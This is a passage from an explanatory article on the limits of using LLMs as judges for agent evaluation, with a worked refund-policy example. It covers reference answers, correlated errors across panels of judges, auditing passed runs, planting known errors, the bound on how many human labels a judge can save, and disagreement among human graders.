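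The reference has to be right, because a wrong one can be worse than none. Judges given references with deliberate mistakes had a kappa of 0.21, compared with 0.46 on the same questions with no reference. References can also contain accidental mistakes. Of the 40 GPT-4-written MT-Bench references the researchers checked, 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. Writing and verifying each finance question and answer took about an hour. Having a person check a model's answer may be enough, since references that GPT-4o wrote and people verified gave a kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for human-written ones.

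The shop can write references for its stored tasks, but not for new live requests. For those, it can at least give the judge the documents the agent was supposed to follow.

### Policy text and tools

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that retrieved three passages for a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, then replied that the passages didn't give a cost. A judge given only this cautious answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When also given the passages, it identified a range of $100 to $300 per square foot in one of them.

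On a benchmark of claims and their sources, three judges had a Youden's J of only about 0.13 to 0.17 when they weren't shown the source, and 0.55 to 0.59 when they were. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the source it did worse than the cheapest judge with it.

Giving the judge more text doesn't always help. Hiding the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the judge's recall by 2 to 5 points, while giving it only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of its recall. For a short refund policy, including everything still seems safer, because a search for the relevant part could miss the parcel clause.

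A reference answer can also make the judge less precise when many answers are acceptable. On news summaries, adding a correct summary beside the article removed 82% of the precision gained by supplying the article. The shop could therefore give the judge a reference for the refund decision, which has one right answer, but not a sample reply for the wording of a refusal. Kumar and colleagues derived their predictions from a theory of control systems, and only 32 of the 81 predictions tested met their thresholds, so their measurements are more useful than their explanation.

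Missing evidence does more damage when the agent acts on the judge's advice. In a test of instruction following, when models revised their answers using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions, the share of requirements they met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling them to revise without feedback raised it to 87%.

A judge can still misread a policy when it has the full text, as the judge in the parcel example did. A more promising approach is for the support manager to add an interpretation to the judge's prompt: "If the first parcel came 34 days ago and the last 20 days ago, refuse the refund." Unlike a reference for a single task, this also works on live runs, but only for rules that somebody knows are confusing.

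The judge can also look for evidence itself. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes judges that score whatever they receive from those that carry out explicit checks. A refund judge with read-only access to the database could find a refund that went through after a timeout. But a judge that thinks the last parcel's delivery date counts will probably look up that date and report that the refund was due.

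### Why extra judges add little

Because a judge from another developer may misread the parcel rule too, researchers have tried panels of several judges that vote. The benefit of a panel depends on how often its members are wrong about the same runs. If r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, the survey statistician Leslie Kish's formula gives the number of independent judges that k judges are worth:

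```
independent judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)
five judges, r = 0.6:  5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 1.47
```

With a correlation of 0.6, even a hundred judges are worth less than 1.7 independent ones, because they largely repeat each other's errors.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. In three of the four tests, the models judged the logical relation between short texts or chose which explanation fitted a story better, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. In the fourth, RewardBench, they chose the better of two chatbot answers.

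| Test | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 1.99 |

Choosing models from different developers hardly helped. On MNLI, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies, and a panel with only the best judge from each family was worth 1.93 judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy made little difference.

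These were short language tests, and the judges included older models such as GPT-4o. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used current judges on essays, chat replies and other texts with human ratings. It compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasoning. Despite Jev's different design, the three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts on 84 of its most confident errors. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%. Some of the 84 may not have been real errors, because human raters had disagreed on most of the items. No panel of judges reliably beat the best single judge.

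Other studies are more favourable to panels. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) cites a 2025 system in which several models reviewed a judge's verdicts and improved on single-model baselines by 8%. Kohli points out that a panel can beat the average judge without beating the best one. But a team needs human labels to find the best judge, so a panel may be a reasonable choice for a team without them.

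Split votes within a panel are also good candidates for human review. On MNLI, the panel was right 90.9% of the time when it was unanimous and 63.1% when it wasn't. But when all the judges make the same mistake, the verdict is unanimous, so reviewing split votes won't catch it.

### Auditing the runs that passed

In the parcel example, the judge passed 800 of version B's 1,000 runs, but 135 of those were failures. If the support manager checks 100 of the 800 at random, she should find about 17 failures (100 × 135/800), and usually between 10 and 24. About 12 of them would be parcel refunds, enough for her to notice the pattern.

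If the shop reviewed only the 200 rejected runs, it would find the 35 good runs that the judge had wrongly rejected, but none of the 135 bad runs that the judge had wrongly passed. Correcting only those 35 would raise version B's score from 80% to 83.5%, further from the true rate of 70%. If the shop reviewed all 200 rejected runs and 100 randomly chosen passed runs, it would get an estimate of about 70%, plus or minus 5.5 percentage points.

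Sending people only the runs where the judge is uncertain has a similar weakness, because a judge can be confident in a wrong answer. In seven of the nine sets of ratings that Rao and Callison-Burch used, the LLM judges were most likely to repeat Jev's errors where Jev was most confident. This method would not send those verdicts to people.

Some audits of the runs a judge passed will find few errors. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, people rejected only about 1.4% of the answers that the judge had passed, but accepted 28% of those it had failed. A random audit of 100 passes would have a 37% chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of them. The shop can improve its chances of finding such faults by checking more runs where the policy is complicated, such as orders shipped in several parcels, and then reweighting the results.

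Auditors shouldn't see the judge's verdict before forming their own. According to *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, people who see a machine's assessment first usually agree with it, even when it is wrong. Hiding the verdict won't work if the auditors know that every run they review passed, so the shop should mix in some rejected runs. Like the people who label a calibration set, the auditors also need to see the order record and the policy.

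Labels from a model are a poor substitute for labels from people. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues for using coded checks alongside judges, but experts scored only 15 of its 54 code samples. A model calibrated on those scores labeled the rest, so the paper's agreement figures, as it acknowledges, mostly compare one model with another. Methods for choosing which runs people should label can have a related limitation. Unell and colleagues' method picks a sample on which the judge agrees with other models about as often as it does overall. This reduces the number of labels needed to measure a judge's reliability, but it won't help people find a mistake that all the models share.

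### Planting known errors

A team can insert known errors into good runs and measure how many the judge catches. For the parcel rule, it could take a correct refund and edit the trace so that the first parcel arrived 34 days ago instead of 20. The judge should pass the original and fail the edited copy. The team needs to test both, because a judge that failed everything would catch every planted error. Planting errors is also the quickest way to get many examples of a rare fault.

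*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) also tests judges on objective correctness, because most earlier benchmarks measured agreement with human preferences. Norman and colleagues showed in their tests that a judge can do well on one kind of benchmark and badly on the other.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, because an edit can leave a contradiction elsewhere in the trace, for example if the agent still mentions the old delivery date. People also plant only the faults they have thought of. If the shop planted only the old kinds of failure and no parcel failures, it would estimate the judge's specificity on version B at 80% instead of 55%, and the corrected score would again hide the fall.

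A low catch rate is therefore a clear warning, but a high one is only weak evidence that the judge catches faults nobody planted. The shop can make its planted errors more realistic by copying failures that audits have found. It can also add a few planted errors to the audit pile to measure how many the human auditors catch.

### How many human labels a judge can save

A judge can reduce the cost of audits, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the agent can at best halve the number of human labels needed to estimate the agent's success rate. The proof assumes that each run either succeeds or fails, that the judge passes or fails it, that people label a random sample of runs, and that the estimate must be right on average.

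Under these assumptions, the best possible method is the optimally weighted form of prediction-powered inference, PPI++. It makes each human label worth at most this many labels without a judge:

```
factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)
```

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true results. If the judge's accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the agent's success rate, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the factor can't exceed 2, no matter how many runs the judge grades.

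If a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the agent has failures, at least half of the judge's rejections are wrong. The judge's mistakes are the failures it misses plus the good runs it rejects. The agent's failures are the ones the judge misses plus the ones it catches. Both totals include the missed failures, so the judge must reject at least as many good runs as bad ones.

Suppose the agent fails 20 of 100 runs and the judge makes 20 mistakes. At best, the judge catches all 20 failures but also rejects 20 good runs. Half of its rejections are then wrong, though all its passes are correct. This gives a ρ² of 0.375 and a factor of 1.6, so 100 human labels with the judge are worth 160 without it. The factor approaches 2 only when the agent almost never fails.

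In experiments by Dorner and colleagues on multiple-choice questions and MT-Bench, the factor stayed below 2 for pass-or-fail verdicts, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often well below 2 even when the judge was somewhat better than the model it graded.

The limit doesn't apply when checking is much easier than doing, and database rows, reference answers and clear policy notes are meant to make checking easier. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the agent, the maximum factor is 4. On version A, the judge was 92% accurate, the agent succeeded 80% of the time, and the factor was 2.3. On version B, the parcel blind spot reduced the factor to 1.5, although the judge was still more accurate than the agent.

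The proof also does not rule out other ways to save on labels. A team can sample different kinds of requests separately, though in the paper's tests the savings rarely exceeded the factor-of-2 limit when compared with ordinary stratified sampling. It can also reuse labels from an old version to evaluate a new one, but the estimate is then right on average only if the judge's error rates haven't changed.

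### Human graders make mistakes too

All these remedies depend on people at some point, and people disagree too. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

Even with a reference answer, the three expert graders in the study by Krumdick and colleagues all gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of answers. On 14%, they reached no consensus or agreed that they weren't sure. The researchers excluded those answers, so the kappas above describe the clearer cases.

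In six of the sets of ratings that Rao and Callison-Burch used, a single rater matched the rounded average of the others 51% to 73% of the time. On one set of long answers, a single rater did so 55% of the time, while the automated judges matched the human label 65% to 72% of the time. But a rule that looked only at whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched the label 68% of the time, so the judges' apparent advantage over people may mean little.

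People's errors are also correlated, though less than models' errors. Kohli estimates that ten people's labels on the three language tests were equivalent to labels from about 4.0 to 5.8 independent people. The answer key was people's majority view, so this estimate can't reveal mistakes that most people make. If the shop's support staff had always counted the 30 days from the last parcel, they would label the wrong refunds as correct, and the judge would agree with them.

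Good evidence helps human graders as well as LLM judges. In *Beyond Case Law*, two of the authors graded answers using the official answer and the relevant legal documents, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.88.
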